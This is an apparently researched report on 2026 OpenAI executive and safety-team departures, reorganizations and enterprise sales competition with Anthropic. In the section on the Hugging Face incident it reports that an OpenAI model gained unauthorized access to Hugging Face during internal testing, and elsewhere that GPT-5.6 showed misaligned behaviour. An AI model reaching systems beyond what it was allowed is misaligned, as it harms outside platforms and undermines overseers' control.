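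Brockman began a sabbatical in August 2024, as other senior people were leaving (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). Two months later, senior leaders expected him back within about a month, but The Information wrote in *Can Greg Brockman Find a Future Back at OpenAI?* that his return would test whether he could coexist with Altman and others. While he was away, Murati and several senior researchers had left, and Altman had consolidated his power.

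Brockman's work on infrastructure gave him a way back. He helped negotiate the deals behind Stargate, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). Peter Hoeschele, an OpenAI executive, told the magazine that Brockman was "some of the secret sauce" that brought partners to an agreement. As an employee, Hoeschele had little reason to say anything else, but the deals were real, and they showed that Brockman could do more than write code.

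Brockman had helped to found OpenAI, built its early systems and negotiated for its data centers, but he had not run a large commercial organization there. Simo had run the Facebook app and Instacart, and Dresser had been chief executive of Slack. OpenAI was therefore replacing an experienced business manager with a trusted engineer just as it prepared to face public investors. Those investors might have liked his technical record and long commitment to the company, but they might also have wondered why he had lost most of his managerial work when Altman became chief executive.

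### Rivalries and sources of friction

The reported tensions among OpenAI's leaders mostly predate 2026. According to Field's report on Zoph, Murati testified at the Musk trial that she could not trust everything Altman said. She had worked closely with him and briefly replaced him as chief executive in November 2023, but by the time she testified she was running a competitor. Her testimony concerned Altman's honesty and is not evidence of a conflict with Brockman.

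Compute has been a more lasting cause of disagreement. Field said in the interview that researchers at OpenAI say they do not get enough of it, the product teams want all of it, and every executive has had trouble dividing it up. She expected Brockman to face this problem too, along with tensions between consumer products, enterprise products, health and personal finance, which treat customers' data very differently. His new position may have made some decisions faster, since the product teams no longer had to bargain with a separate head of infrastructure. Researchers had more reason to worry, because Brockman had a large say in the supply of chips and was also responsible for ChatGPT, which might compete with them for those chips.

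Brockman's politics were another possible source of trouble. He gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports President Donald Trump. Altman said publicly that the donation was personal, but it became harder to separate from OpenAI once Brockman was running the company's daily business. Field expected the donation to help OpenAI with the administration, from which it wanted light, voluntary regulation, but to hurt Brockman among employees. Her prediction about OpenAI's employees was a guess based on interviews with workers at many technology companies.

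Field also speculated about whether Brockman might eventually replace Altman. She could imagine Altman becoming chairman if the IPO went badly or he came under heavy public criticism, and she thought Brockman would gladly succeed him. But she added that Altman likes being in charge and would be reluctant to give up a title he had fought for. She did not report any attempt by Brockman to push him out. In the summer of 2026 their interests were fairly well aligned, because Altman had wanted to do less daily management for more than a year and Brockman was willing to take it on.

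## Departures from the safety and ethics teams, July and August 2026

In the same week that Fidji Simo resigned, two of OpenAI's senior safety staff, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, told colleagues that they were leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left in July, though Bakalar's exit did not become public until 10 August. None of the four worked in sales or operations, so if they left for the same reason as the business managers, Greg Brockman's wish to choose his own commercial team cannot be the whole explanation.

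### Joshua Achiam and the mission alignment team

Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017. In September 2024 Altman put him in charge of a new mission alignment team, which was supposed to promote the company's stated mission. Early in 2026 OpenAI broke up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam then became chief futurist, to study the risks and benefits that more capable AI might bring.

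Achiam announced his exit on social media on 7 July, San Francisco time, less than six months after becoming chief futurist. His last day was 24 July. *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦盛, 2026) gives a Chinese version of the announcement. Achiam wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving. He said that he had been thinking about it for a long time, that the moment felt right, and that people could now work for the same mission from outside the leading AI companies. He also expressed hope for a peaceful and very prosperous future, and ended the post with a wish for safe artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had not said whether anyone would replace him.

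Achiam's friendly post does not prove that he was content, because people are usually polite when they leave a job. But if he had left in protest, he would probably have said so, since he did not avoid arguments about safety. He testified at the Musk trial that Musk had insulted him in front of colleagues during a heated dispute on the subject, and that several of them, including Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, thanked him afterwards. A simpler possibility than protest is that he began to think about leaving when he lost his team in February, which fits his remark that the idea was not new.

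### Johannes Heidecke and the merger of safety with research

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, after his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported on Friday 10 July that Heidecke had told staff that week he was leaving.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend). Her new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

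As his reason, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A spokesperson told Business Insider, according to a Chinese-language summary in 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), that people cannot make good safety decisions without understanding what a model can do, or good research decisions without understanding the possible effects on safety.

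This argument has some merit. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before its release can do little except delay it, while one that works alongside the researchers can influence how they train it. The drawback is that safety no longer has a separate leader whose only job is to object. Glaese was now responsible for research as well, and if safety and research conflicted, she would have to resolve the conflict herself or take it to Chen, who also ran research. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that week, and the company acknowledged that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones.

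Heidecke did not publicly explain his decision. Zeff wrote that Heidecke's departure followed a reorganization intended to bring safety and research closer together, so he may have left because his job was shrinking. He may also have already decided to go, and OpenAI may have used the vacancy to complete the merger. Chen's memo fits either account because it covered both Heidecke's replacement and the new reporting lines.

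OpenAI had trouble keeping safety leaders long before it planned an IPO. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led its "superalignment" work on controlling AI smarter than people, both left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved their team and moved the remaining members to other research groups, much as it did with Achiam's team two years later. Business Insider listed eight leaders who had left safety-focused teams in recent years, and the AI commentator Andrew Curran compared the position to a cursed teaching post in Harry Potter.

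### Other changes to the alignment and preparedness teams

The reorganization continued after Chen's memo. In mid-August Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". OpenAI's public defense of the changes was Chen's argument from July that safety staff would have more influence if they worked closely with the people building the models.

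OpenAI was more direct in disputing a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause severe or catastrophic harm and worked on ways to reduce the danger. Its senior staff moved into existing teams, where each took charge of preparedness for one field, such as biology or cybersecurity, according to *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim on 17 August. OpenAI said the team still existed, according to an update the next day to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

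The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have kept a preparedness team in name, with some of its staff, while sending the senior people to work for other managers. In that case, what would matter most is who could still delay a release, and neither the newspaper's description nor OpenAI's denial makes that clear.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal testing. The dates of the two best-known safety departures do not support the idea that the incident led to them, although articles about the departures often mention it.

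| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Achiam announces that he will leave |
| 9 July | Simo tells staff that she will step down |
| 10 July | WIRED reports Heidecke's departure and the merger of safety with research |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack but does not name OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible |
| 24 July | Achiam's last day |
| Late July | Bakalar leaves; OpenAI reportedly breaks up the preparedness team |
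| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it will slow work on its next model, Astra |
| 10 August | The Financial Times reports Bakalar's exit |

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Heidecke told colleagues about his departure at least six days before Hugging Face made the attack public and at least 11 days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, so he could not have been reacting to the public criticism. He could have left over the incident only if he had learned of it earlier inside OpenAI, and Zeff does not mention that he had. The same is true of Achiam, who left three days after OpenAI's confirmation but had set that date more than two weeks before.

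Bakalar, by contrast, left after OpenAI's confirmation, if IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026) correctly dates her exit to the end of July. A connection is therefore possible, but there is no evidence for one beyond the timing.

The incident made the vacancies more awkward for OpenAI. The US government restricted the release of powerful models, and OpenAI slowed the development of Astra to strengthen its internal security. The company therefore had to answer questions about its safety work while it had an interim head of safety systems, no chief futurist and, as the public soon learned, no head of ethics.

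The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that two employees had warned top executives about security months before the incident. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This is good evidence that release dates put pressure on the people who tested the models, but it does not connect that pressure to the departure of Achiam, Heidecke, Agarwal or Bakalar.

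### Chloé Bakalar's unannounced exit

Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025 as AI ethics lead, the post that headlines call "head of ethics". She had previously spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and built the company's AI ethics programs. She had also held academic posts at Princeton, Temple and University College London. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* revealed that she had left in July without a public announcement.

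According to one unnamed person familiar with the role, Bakalar's work covered ethical approaches to developing models, the ways people interact with AI, and the debate over whether machines could be conscious. The same person added that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had no replacement for her. *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»* (روزنر- الدين and كريدل, 2026), an Arabic version of the report, includes the word "yet" in the statement about a replacement, and its headline calls her exit a resignation. The English version uses only the word "left", so it is unclear whether she chose to go or OpenAI ended the post.

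Bakalar declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked her and told the newspaper that "AI ethics doesn’t live with one owner or team at OpenAI", because several research teams considered ethical questions as they built the models. The spokesperson also mentioned safety systems that OpenAI had introduced in recent months to prevent models from misbehaving.

Bakalar had made a very similar point at a recent conference, where she said that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no single person should be "the moral centre of an AI developer". But her job was to lead the work, and she wanted others to share it. After she left, OpenAI used much the same principle to explain why it could manage without anyone in the role. The research teams may well have taken ethics seriously, but none of them had been hired to work on it full time.

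OpenAI had reason not to publicize her exit. It had lost Achiam and Heidecke by the end of July, and it had just admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face incident. However, companies do not announce every departure, and an ethics lead is less senior than a chief operating officer. The news of her exit might have attracted less attention at another time, but Brad Lightcap announced his departure the next day, and journalists began to list the two together.

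Axios reported that Agarwal had previously led AI safety teams and left in July, but it did not give an exact date, a reason or the name of a successor.

### Whether the safety and commercial exits share a cause

OpenAI described the recent executive departures as part of streamlining the organization before its IPO, according to 凤凰网科技. The article discusses Bakalar and the preparedness team as well as Lightcap and Denise Dresser, so the explanation appears to cover both groups, which is some evidence of a connection between them.

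A month earlier, 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) had counted at least 11 departures of executives and project leaders since April, in areas including video, chips and safety. It attributed them all to OpenAI's earlier decision to move people and money from exploratory work to products that would sell. This explains the exits of Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles well, because OpenAI closed or broke up what they ran. It might also explain Achiam's, since he had lost his team. It fits Heidecke's less well, because OpenAI did not close the safety teams, and Chen's memo described the demands on them as growing.

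The pace of releases is a more convincing link. Chen gave it as the reason for merging safety with research, and executives made the same argument to the employees who spoke up about security. OpenAI was releasing models faster partly because it was competing with Anthropic for customers, and that competition was also why it was changing its sales leadership. Both groups of managers were therefore working under the same pressure, even if they left for different reasons.

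The changes to the product and safety teams also looked alike. In May, Brockman combined separate product teams into one organization, and in July, Chen put the separate safety teams under a research executive. In both cases OpenAI removed a layer of independent leadership and asked staff to work more closely with the people building the models. OpenAI had reorganized nearly six times in 2026 by mid-August, and some employees were frustrated with the constant change. The company responded that it moved at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid to change its structure. With so many reorganizations, some managers across the company were likely to lose jobs they liked.

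But different people made the decisions. Chen arranged the new safety structure. Zeff reported that Brockman ran products and, from the week of Simo's resignation, also "go-to-market strategy", meaning how OpenAI sells and distributes its products. There is no sign that Brockman pushed out Heidecke or Bakalar. One of Axios's unnamed sources called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but the article covers the safety exits separately and does not apply that judgment to them.

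None of the four blamed the IPO or the company's commercial plans. Achiam denied having a particular reason for leaving, Bakalar declined to comment, and neither Heidecke nor Agarwal gave a reason in public. By contrast, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called its culture "broken" when he resigned that autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Former employees may have legal or financial reasons to keep quiet, so silence is weak evidence, but it does not support a shared cause.

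The departures were also more spread out than some reports suggest. Achiam and Heidecke made their decisions known about a month before Lightcap announced his, and Bakalar had already been gone for around two weeks by then, though news of her exit came out only in August. Axios wrote on 14 August that Lightcap had announced his departure that week "along with" the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist.

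The company's tender offers could have made it easier for people in both groups to leave before the IPO. Achiam had been at OpenAI for nine years, Lightcap for eight and Heidecke for about five. Bakalar and Dresser had each been there for less than a year, so this explanation fits them much less well.

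## Brad Lightcap's departure, 11 August

Brad Lightcap announced on Tuesday 11 August 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, the day after Chloé Bakalar's exit became public. He had worked there for eight years and had set up most of its business departments. But he had stepped down as chief operating officer in April and had since worked on deals and investments instead of managing large teams.

### From Y Combinator to OpenAI

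Lightcap graduated from Duke University and began as an investment banking analyst at J.P. Morgan. He later led finance and operations projects at the file storage company Dropbox, then joined Y Combinator Continuity, according to Fortune (2025). Y Combinator invests in very young companies and trains their founders, and Continuity was its fund for more mature ones. Altman ran Y Combinator at the time. By March 2025, he and Lightcap had worked together for nine years, since about 2016, two years before Lightcap joined OpenAI.

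Lightcap first came across OpenAI while assessing technically ambitious companies for Y Combinator. In 2018 it was still a nonprofit with about 40 employees, no product and no clear source of revenue. Altman asked Lightcap to help him find a finance chief. 王涵 (2026) reports in *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业*, which draws partly on CNBC, that Lightcap interviewed more than 20 people and none of them wanted the job. Lightcap and Altman told much the same story on a podcast, 20VC's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap on The Future of Foundation Models* (2024). A published summary of the episode puts the number of failed attempts at 25 and says Lightcap took the job himself out of embarrassment.

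Lightcap became the first business-side employee of what he later called a "sleepy nonprofit", as Nusca recalled. In his farewell message, he wrote that Altman had introduced him to Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He was pitched on the idea that artificial general intelligence might be within reach because models improved predictably as they grew, according to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap*.

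### The departments he built

Lightcap was chief financial officer from 2018 to 2022, but his work extended well beyond finance. He wrote in August 2026 that he had built "the first versions of most of our operations and business teams", listing finance, legal, people (hiring and personnel), corporate security, sales, government relations and partnerships. His claim is credible because Altman had described his work in similar terms years before the departure. When Altman promoted Lightcap on 5 May 2022, he credited him with expanding the company's "structure, team, and capital base" while in charge of finance, legal, people and operations.

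Altman (2022) wrote in *OpenAI leadership team update* that Lightcap, as chief operating officer, would also work with the teams that turned research into products and "sharpen our business and commercial strategies". Lightcap continued to manage the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. In the same announcement, Brockman became president and Mira Murati became chief technology officer. Brockman was then training the company's main AI systems, while Lightcap managed its operations. By the summer of 2026 Brockman was running operations as well, and after Lightcap left, Brockman was the only one of the three still at OpenAI.

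ChatGPT came out about half a year after Lightcap's promotion. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies. Lightcap later told CNBC that customers had come from every direction. 王涵 reports that he expanded the team that dealt with them from about 50 people to more than 700 by the middle of 2025. The team included sales representatives, staff who helped clients use the products, and people who worked with outside developers and strategic partners. OpenAI later hired Denise Dresser to lead this sales force.

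### The wider powers of March 2025

By early 2025 people outside OpenAI had begun to see Lightcap as a possible chief executive, though not necessarily of OpenAI. Recruiters and consultants repeatedly mentioned him while Fortune was preparing a ranking of likely future chief executives. He was not eligible because the list covered only people at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue.

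On 24 March 2025 Altman gave Lightcap responsibility for OpenAI's "business and day-to-day operations" and for what he called global deployment, getting its models into use around the world. "It was clear to me 9 years ago that Brad was exceptional," Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap's job to include business oversight*, a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami, said that Altman was turning to research and products, and described Lightcap's enlarged job as public-facing. OpenAI was then close to a $40 billion investment from SoftBank and had just begun Stargate, so whoever ran its business and infrastructure could expect to meet many investors and partners.

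By the end of 2025, Simo, Brockman and Dresser had each taken over part of this authority. When Lightcap moved to special projects in April 2026, he gave up what remained of a job that had been shrinking for almost a year.

He still spoke for the company in that period. In December 2025, he discussed the "code red", Altman's instruction to staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, in an interview at a Fortune conference. Lightcap said it would force OpenAI to focus, according to Fortune's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force* (2025). Simo made much the same argument to staff three months later.

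### Special projects and the OpenAI Deployment Company

The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* links Lightcap to the integration of io, a hardware startup founded by the designer Jony Ive. Lightcap had publicly welcomed the io team in 2025. But from April, as Bloomberg reported at the time, one of his main tasks was the joint venture mentioned in Simo's memo. OpenAI launched it on 11 May as the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo.

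Many large companies have bought access to AI models but struggle to make them part of their ordinary work. The Deployment Company sends in specialists known as forward deployed engineers, who work inside the client's organization. In a typical project, according to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the engineers first study where AI could be most valuable, then agree with the client's managers on a small number of tasks to change. Next, they build and test a system that connects OpenAI's models to the client's data, software and controls, and put it into daily use.

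In one project, OpenAI's in-house engineers worked with the Spanish bank BBVA, which had spent months on an AI tool for analyzing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, 赵颖's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. BBVA is a friendly client, as it is also one of the Deployment Company's founding partners. These projects last from a few months to several years and usually need one to five engineers, so the venture has to hire many people to serve many clients.

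The Deployment Company got most of its first engineers by buying other companies. OpenAI agreed to acquire Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm whose clients included the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. The deal would bring in about 150 specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the Deployment Company had agreed in July to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would raise the number of engineers to several hundred. OpenAI also planned to lend the Deployment Company some of its own staff.

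OpenAI said that 19 investment firms, consultancies and technology companies had joined the venture. Its announcement named 15 of them:

| Role | Firms |
|---|---|
| Lead partner | TPG |
| Co-lead founding partners | Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| Other founding partners | B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus, WCAS |
| Consulting and technology firms that invested | Bain & Company, Capgemini, McKinsey & Company |

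The investor Advent International's copy of the announcement, *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence*, also names the investment firm Thrive.

The partners' contacts matter as much as their money, because a private equity firm can encourage all the companies it owns to use the same supplier. OpenAI said its partners backed more than 2,000 businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* describes the plan as turning those businesses into a "captive distribution channel". The consultancies are in a more awkward position, because the Deployment Company's engineers could take over some of the work that clients now pay them for.

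The venture raised $4 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money, or $14 billion with it. An ordinary share purchase at that price would have given the investors about 29 percent. However, Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that the investors would receive a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 percent and that their profits were capped, terms OpenAI left out of its announcement. The guarantee is annual and lasts five years, according to The Next Web.

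This makes the investment resemble an expensive loan. If the guarantee applied to the whole $4 billion, the investors would be owed $3.5 billion on top of their money after five years, or about $5 billion if the returns compounded. The real amount could be lower, because the Financial Times said the guarantee was for the private equity investors, and not all of the partners are private equity firms. OpenAI presumably offered these terms because the partners could bring in customers quickly. The limit on profits also means OpenAI would keep most of the gains if the venture did very well.

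OpenAI reportedly invested $500 million at the start, with an option to add up to $1.5 billion. It also received super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*. Its majority ownership and these extra votes give OpenAI control of the venture.

Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, previously led a team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers at OpenAI. He thinks the gap between what AI models can do and how people use them has never been wider. OpenAI's launch announcement did not name a chief executive or mention Lightcap, so it is hard to tell how much of the daily work Lightcap did. His experience was in arranging investments and partnerships. By the time he announced his exit, the venture had its investors and had agreed to buy two engineering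 firms. It was still choosing its first clients after the Northslope deal, which suggests that the commercial work had barely begun.

### The announcement of 11 August

Lightcap announced his departure on X and sent a similar memo to staff the same day. He called it "bittersweet" to leave to "start something new". He wrote that in recent months he had been "focused on the next horizon" and on what might prevent OpenAI from achieving its mission. He believed there were "a few important new things the world will need to get right" in the coming period.

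Lightcap did not say what those things were or whether he would found a company, but he promised to share more soon. Forlini pointed out that they could have been political, or concerned infrastructure or the public's acceptance of AI. 王涵 took the words "start something new" as a hint that Lightcap would found a company.

The rest of the message was warm. Lightcap wrote that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever", that success in its mission felt "within sight", and that he was "not going far" and planned to help the company "from a different vantage point". He ended with an old joke among OpenAI's staff, that "the real AGI is the friends you made" along the way. He also said he would stay a few more weeks to help with the handover. Forlini thought it would be a major shock if Lightcap joined a competitor.

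Altman replied to the post. He thanked Lightcap for everything he had done, wrote that OpenAI could not have come so far without him, and said he looked forward to working with him again, according to the Chinese translation that 王涵 published with an image of the reply. Some English-language coverage missed the reply. Forlini wrote early that afternoon, Eastern time, that neither Altman nor Brockman had commented publicly so far. The Next Web called it unusual that no major outlet had carried a statement from Altman, who normally writes kindly about departing colleagues. Since Altman did reply, and kindly, his supposed silence is not evidence of a quarrel.

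### His reasons for leaving

Lightcap's own explanation is plausible. He had worked as a startup investor before joining OpenAI and managed a startup fund while there. He had also spent eight years building departments from nothing as OpenAI grew from a 40-person laboratory into one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Someone with that background might well want to start again, and he could probably afford to, especially as OpenAI had completed a purchase of employees' shares the day before.

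However, he wrote that his attention had turned to other problems over "the last few months", roughly the period since he stopped being chief operating officer. Losing the post may have made him want to leave. The new job, with fewer people to manage, may also have given him time to think about what to do next.

His prospects at OpenAI had also worsened since Altman put him in charge of the whole business in March 2025. When Simo resigned in July 2026, Lightcap might have hoped to regain some of the work he had lost, but most of it went to Brockman. Lightcap announced his departure about a month later. This sequence is the best argument that he left because he could not be promoted, although he never said so and may not have wanted a promotion.

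It is harder to argue that OpenAI forced Lightcap out in August. Forlini, The Next Web and Open Magazine do not quote anyone saying that Altman or Brockman asked him to leave. He stayed on to help with the handover, and Altman expected to work with him again. By contrast, Brockman initiated Dresser's exit the same week.

Axios nevertheless treated both exits as part of one change. It wrote that strategy explained OpenAI's recent personnel changes better than the general movement of talent between AI companies, and it connected them with Brockman's effort to build his own leadership team. This does not explain Lightcap's exit very well. Lightcap had handed sales to Dresser in April, so Brockman did not need to remove him to appoint a new sales chief. A planned change of management may explain why Lightcap lost his old post, but Simo announced that move, when Brockman was only starting to cover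 for her.

The Next Web was suspicious of the timing for another reason: it argued that executives do not usually leave a company shortly before its IPO without a motive, and Lightcap had offered only his optimism about the mission. But an employee who resigns normally keeps the shares he has earned, so Lightcap could still profit from an IPO without staying until it happened. Those shares would also give him a reason to speak well of the company in public. Both his departure and his statement that he believed in OpenAI more than ever are therefore weak evidence about the health of its business.

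### The effect on OpenAI

Open Magazine, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI did not expect Lightcap's departure to affect its operations much because he had already stepped back from daily management. The magazine described the exit as the end of a transition that had begun in April. But Forlini called it the most significant of that year's departures because of Lightcap's long service and his part in creating the company's basic structure.

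Both judgments are reasonable. No department lost its leader on 11 August, and the Deployment Company had its funding and engineers. But OpenAI lost someone who had known its finances, contracts and partners since 2018, while it was preparing to explain its business to public investors. Its reassurance also depended on the people who had taken over his work in April, and two days later it replaced Dresser, who had taken on most of that work.

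## Denise Dresser's replacement as revenue chief, 13 August

OpenAI announced on Thursday 13 August 2026 that Dali Rajic would replace Denise Dresser as chief revenue officer. Dresser was still running sales to businesses, and much else, that week, whereas Brad Lightcap had stepped back from daily management months before he left. Sales to businesses were then overtaking OpenAI's income from consumers.

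### Why OpenAI hired the head of Slack

When OpenAI hired Dresser in December 2025, Fortune (2025) called the appointment a message to wary investors that the company was serious about making a profit. Dresser had spent 14 years at Salesforce, a business software company, where she led teams that sold to some of its largest customers, helped integrate Slack after Salesforce agreed to buy it for $27.7 billion, and became Slack's chief executive in 2023.

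When it announced Dresser's appointment, OpenAI wrote that companies were moving past "single-use tools and pilots" and wanted AI they could depend on throughout the organization. Walmart, Morgan Stanley and Target were already customers. Dresser's task was to get such companies to use the models in much of their daily work, which would earn OpenAI far more than a trial in one department. Simo said Dresser had "led that kind of shift before". The Stack described the job as helping the "nerdy frontier lab learn how to sell AI to the enterprise".

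### How large companies buy AI

An individual can subscribe to ChatGPT with a card for a fixed monthly price. A large company may take months to decide, because the staff who would use the product, the executive with the budget, the lawyers and the security team can all delay the purchase. OpenAI therefore needs many more salespeople for companies than for individual subscribers.

Many companies also pay by use, which AI developers measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A new contract may bring in little money until the customer's staff start using the models heavily, and most companies' staff don't. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July 2026 the median business spent $11.95 per employee, while the top 1 percent spent a median of $7,400,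 about 600 times as much. A sales chief can bring in more revenue from a few customers who use AI heavily than from many who hardly use it.

The heaviest users are the most likely to worry about cost. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* mentions that by May, Uber's technology chief had said the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that business customers had moved on from "tokenmaxxing" (letting staff run up open-ended AI bills) and were now comparing prices, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

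OpenAI's sales staff therefore had to show customers that the spending paid off, but the company's research was of limited help. On the day of the announcement about Dresser, Forlini (2026) criticized OpenAI in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* for leaving out return on investment. OpenAI's research found no correlation between a company's use of AI and its revenue per employee.

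It is unclear how well suppliers can keep these customers. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, considers the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools minimal. Yet only 11 percent of teams in a 2025 survey had recently changed suppliers, according to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Both can be true if companies add a second supplier without dropping the first. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that the heaviest spenders use several suppliers. OpenAI could therefore keep a customer while most of that customer's new spending went to Anthropic.

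### Where OpenAI stood against Anthropic

OpenAI lost its lead among American businesses to Anthropic during Dresser's first months. Ramp measures the share of businesses on its platform that pay each AI company. In January 2026, as Dresser started work, OpenAI was ahead by more than 16 percentage points, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. By April, Anthropic had passed OpenAI for the first time, after quadrupling its share in a year while OpenAI's hardly changed. Anthropic's lead then grew slowly, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and the July figures.

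| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 35.9% | 19.5% | OpenAI by 16.4 points |
| April | 32.3% | 34.4% | Anthropic by 2.1 points |
| May (new method) | 39.5% | 41.0% | Anthropic by 1.5 points |
| June (new method) | 39.5% | 42.4% | Anthropic by 2.9 points |
| July (new method) | 39.7% | 43.5% | Anthropic by 3.8 points |

OpenAI's share appears to jump between April and May because Ramp changed its method to capture more of what companies spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. By the new method, OpenAI's share fell slightly in May. In August Anthropic's share rose again, to 43.8 percent, and its lead grew, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

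Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that these figures cover more than 70,000 American businesses but lean toward technology companies and leave out large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers. This omission matters for judging Dresser because large enterprises were the customers she knew best. Ramp's count also gives a company that buys one subscription the same weight as one that spends millions. Kharazian said in late August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic on Ramp's platform in the third quarter, although Ramp would not release the amounts.

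Surveys of enterprise spending on language models disagree about whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share at 32 percent in mid-2025 and OpenAI's at 25 percent, down from 50 percent in 2023. PitchBook (2026) gives 40 percent for Anthropic and 27 percent for OpenAI, but Menlo published the same shares in December 2025, so PitchBook's figures may not be independent confirmation. A survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56 percent. Each investor's survey favored the company it had invested in, which is a reason to distrust the exact shares. But a16z also found that Anthropic was taking share from OpenAI, and this finding is more convincing than either ranking because it was unfavorable to a company a16z had invested in.

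In her April memo to staff, Dresser disputed Anthropic's lead in revenue and called its annualized figure "inflated", Axios reported. She objected that Anthropic counted the full amount of its sales through Amazon and Google as revenue, including the part those companies kept. OpenAI estimated that this and other accounting choices added about $8 billion, according to Gizmodo. Without that amount, Anthropic's figure would have fallen from $30 billion to $22 billion, just below OpenAI's $24 billion. As OpenAI's revenue chief, Dresser had an obvious interest in the lower figure.

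Dresser also wrote in the memo that Anthropic had built its message to customers on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She predicted that OpenAI's more positive message would win over time. By the summer OpenAI's leaders were more modest. Quartz (2026) reported that Bret Taylor, the board's chair, acknowledged at a staff meeting on 29 July that the company had been playing catch-up.

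### Dresser's record

In January, Friar said business customers accounted for about 40 percent of revenue, and in April Dresser said OpenAI was on track to reach its target of nearly 50 percent by the end of the year, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. On 14 August, the day after OpenAI announced Dresser's exit, Friar told shareholders that revenue from businesses had already passed revenue from consumers. She said sales to businesses had grown much faster than the company had planned, according to The Next Web.

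OpenAI also had more than two million business customers by then, up from more than one million when it hired Dresser. The numbers are round, but they suggest that most of the doubling OpenAI reported for the past year happened while she was there.

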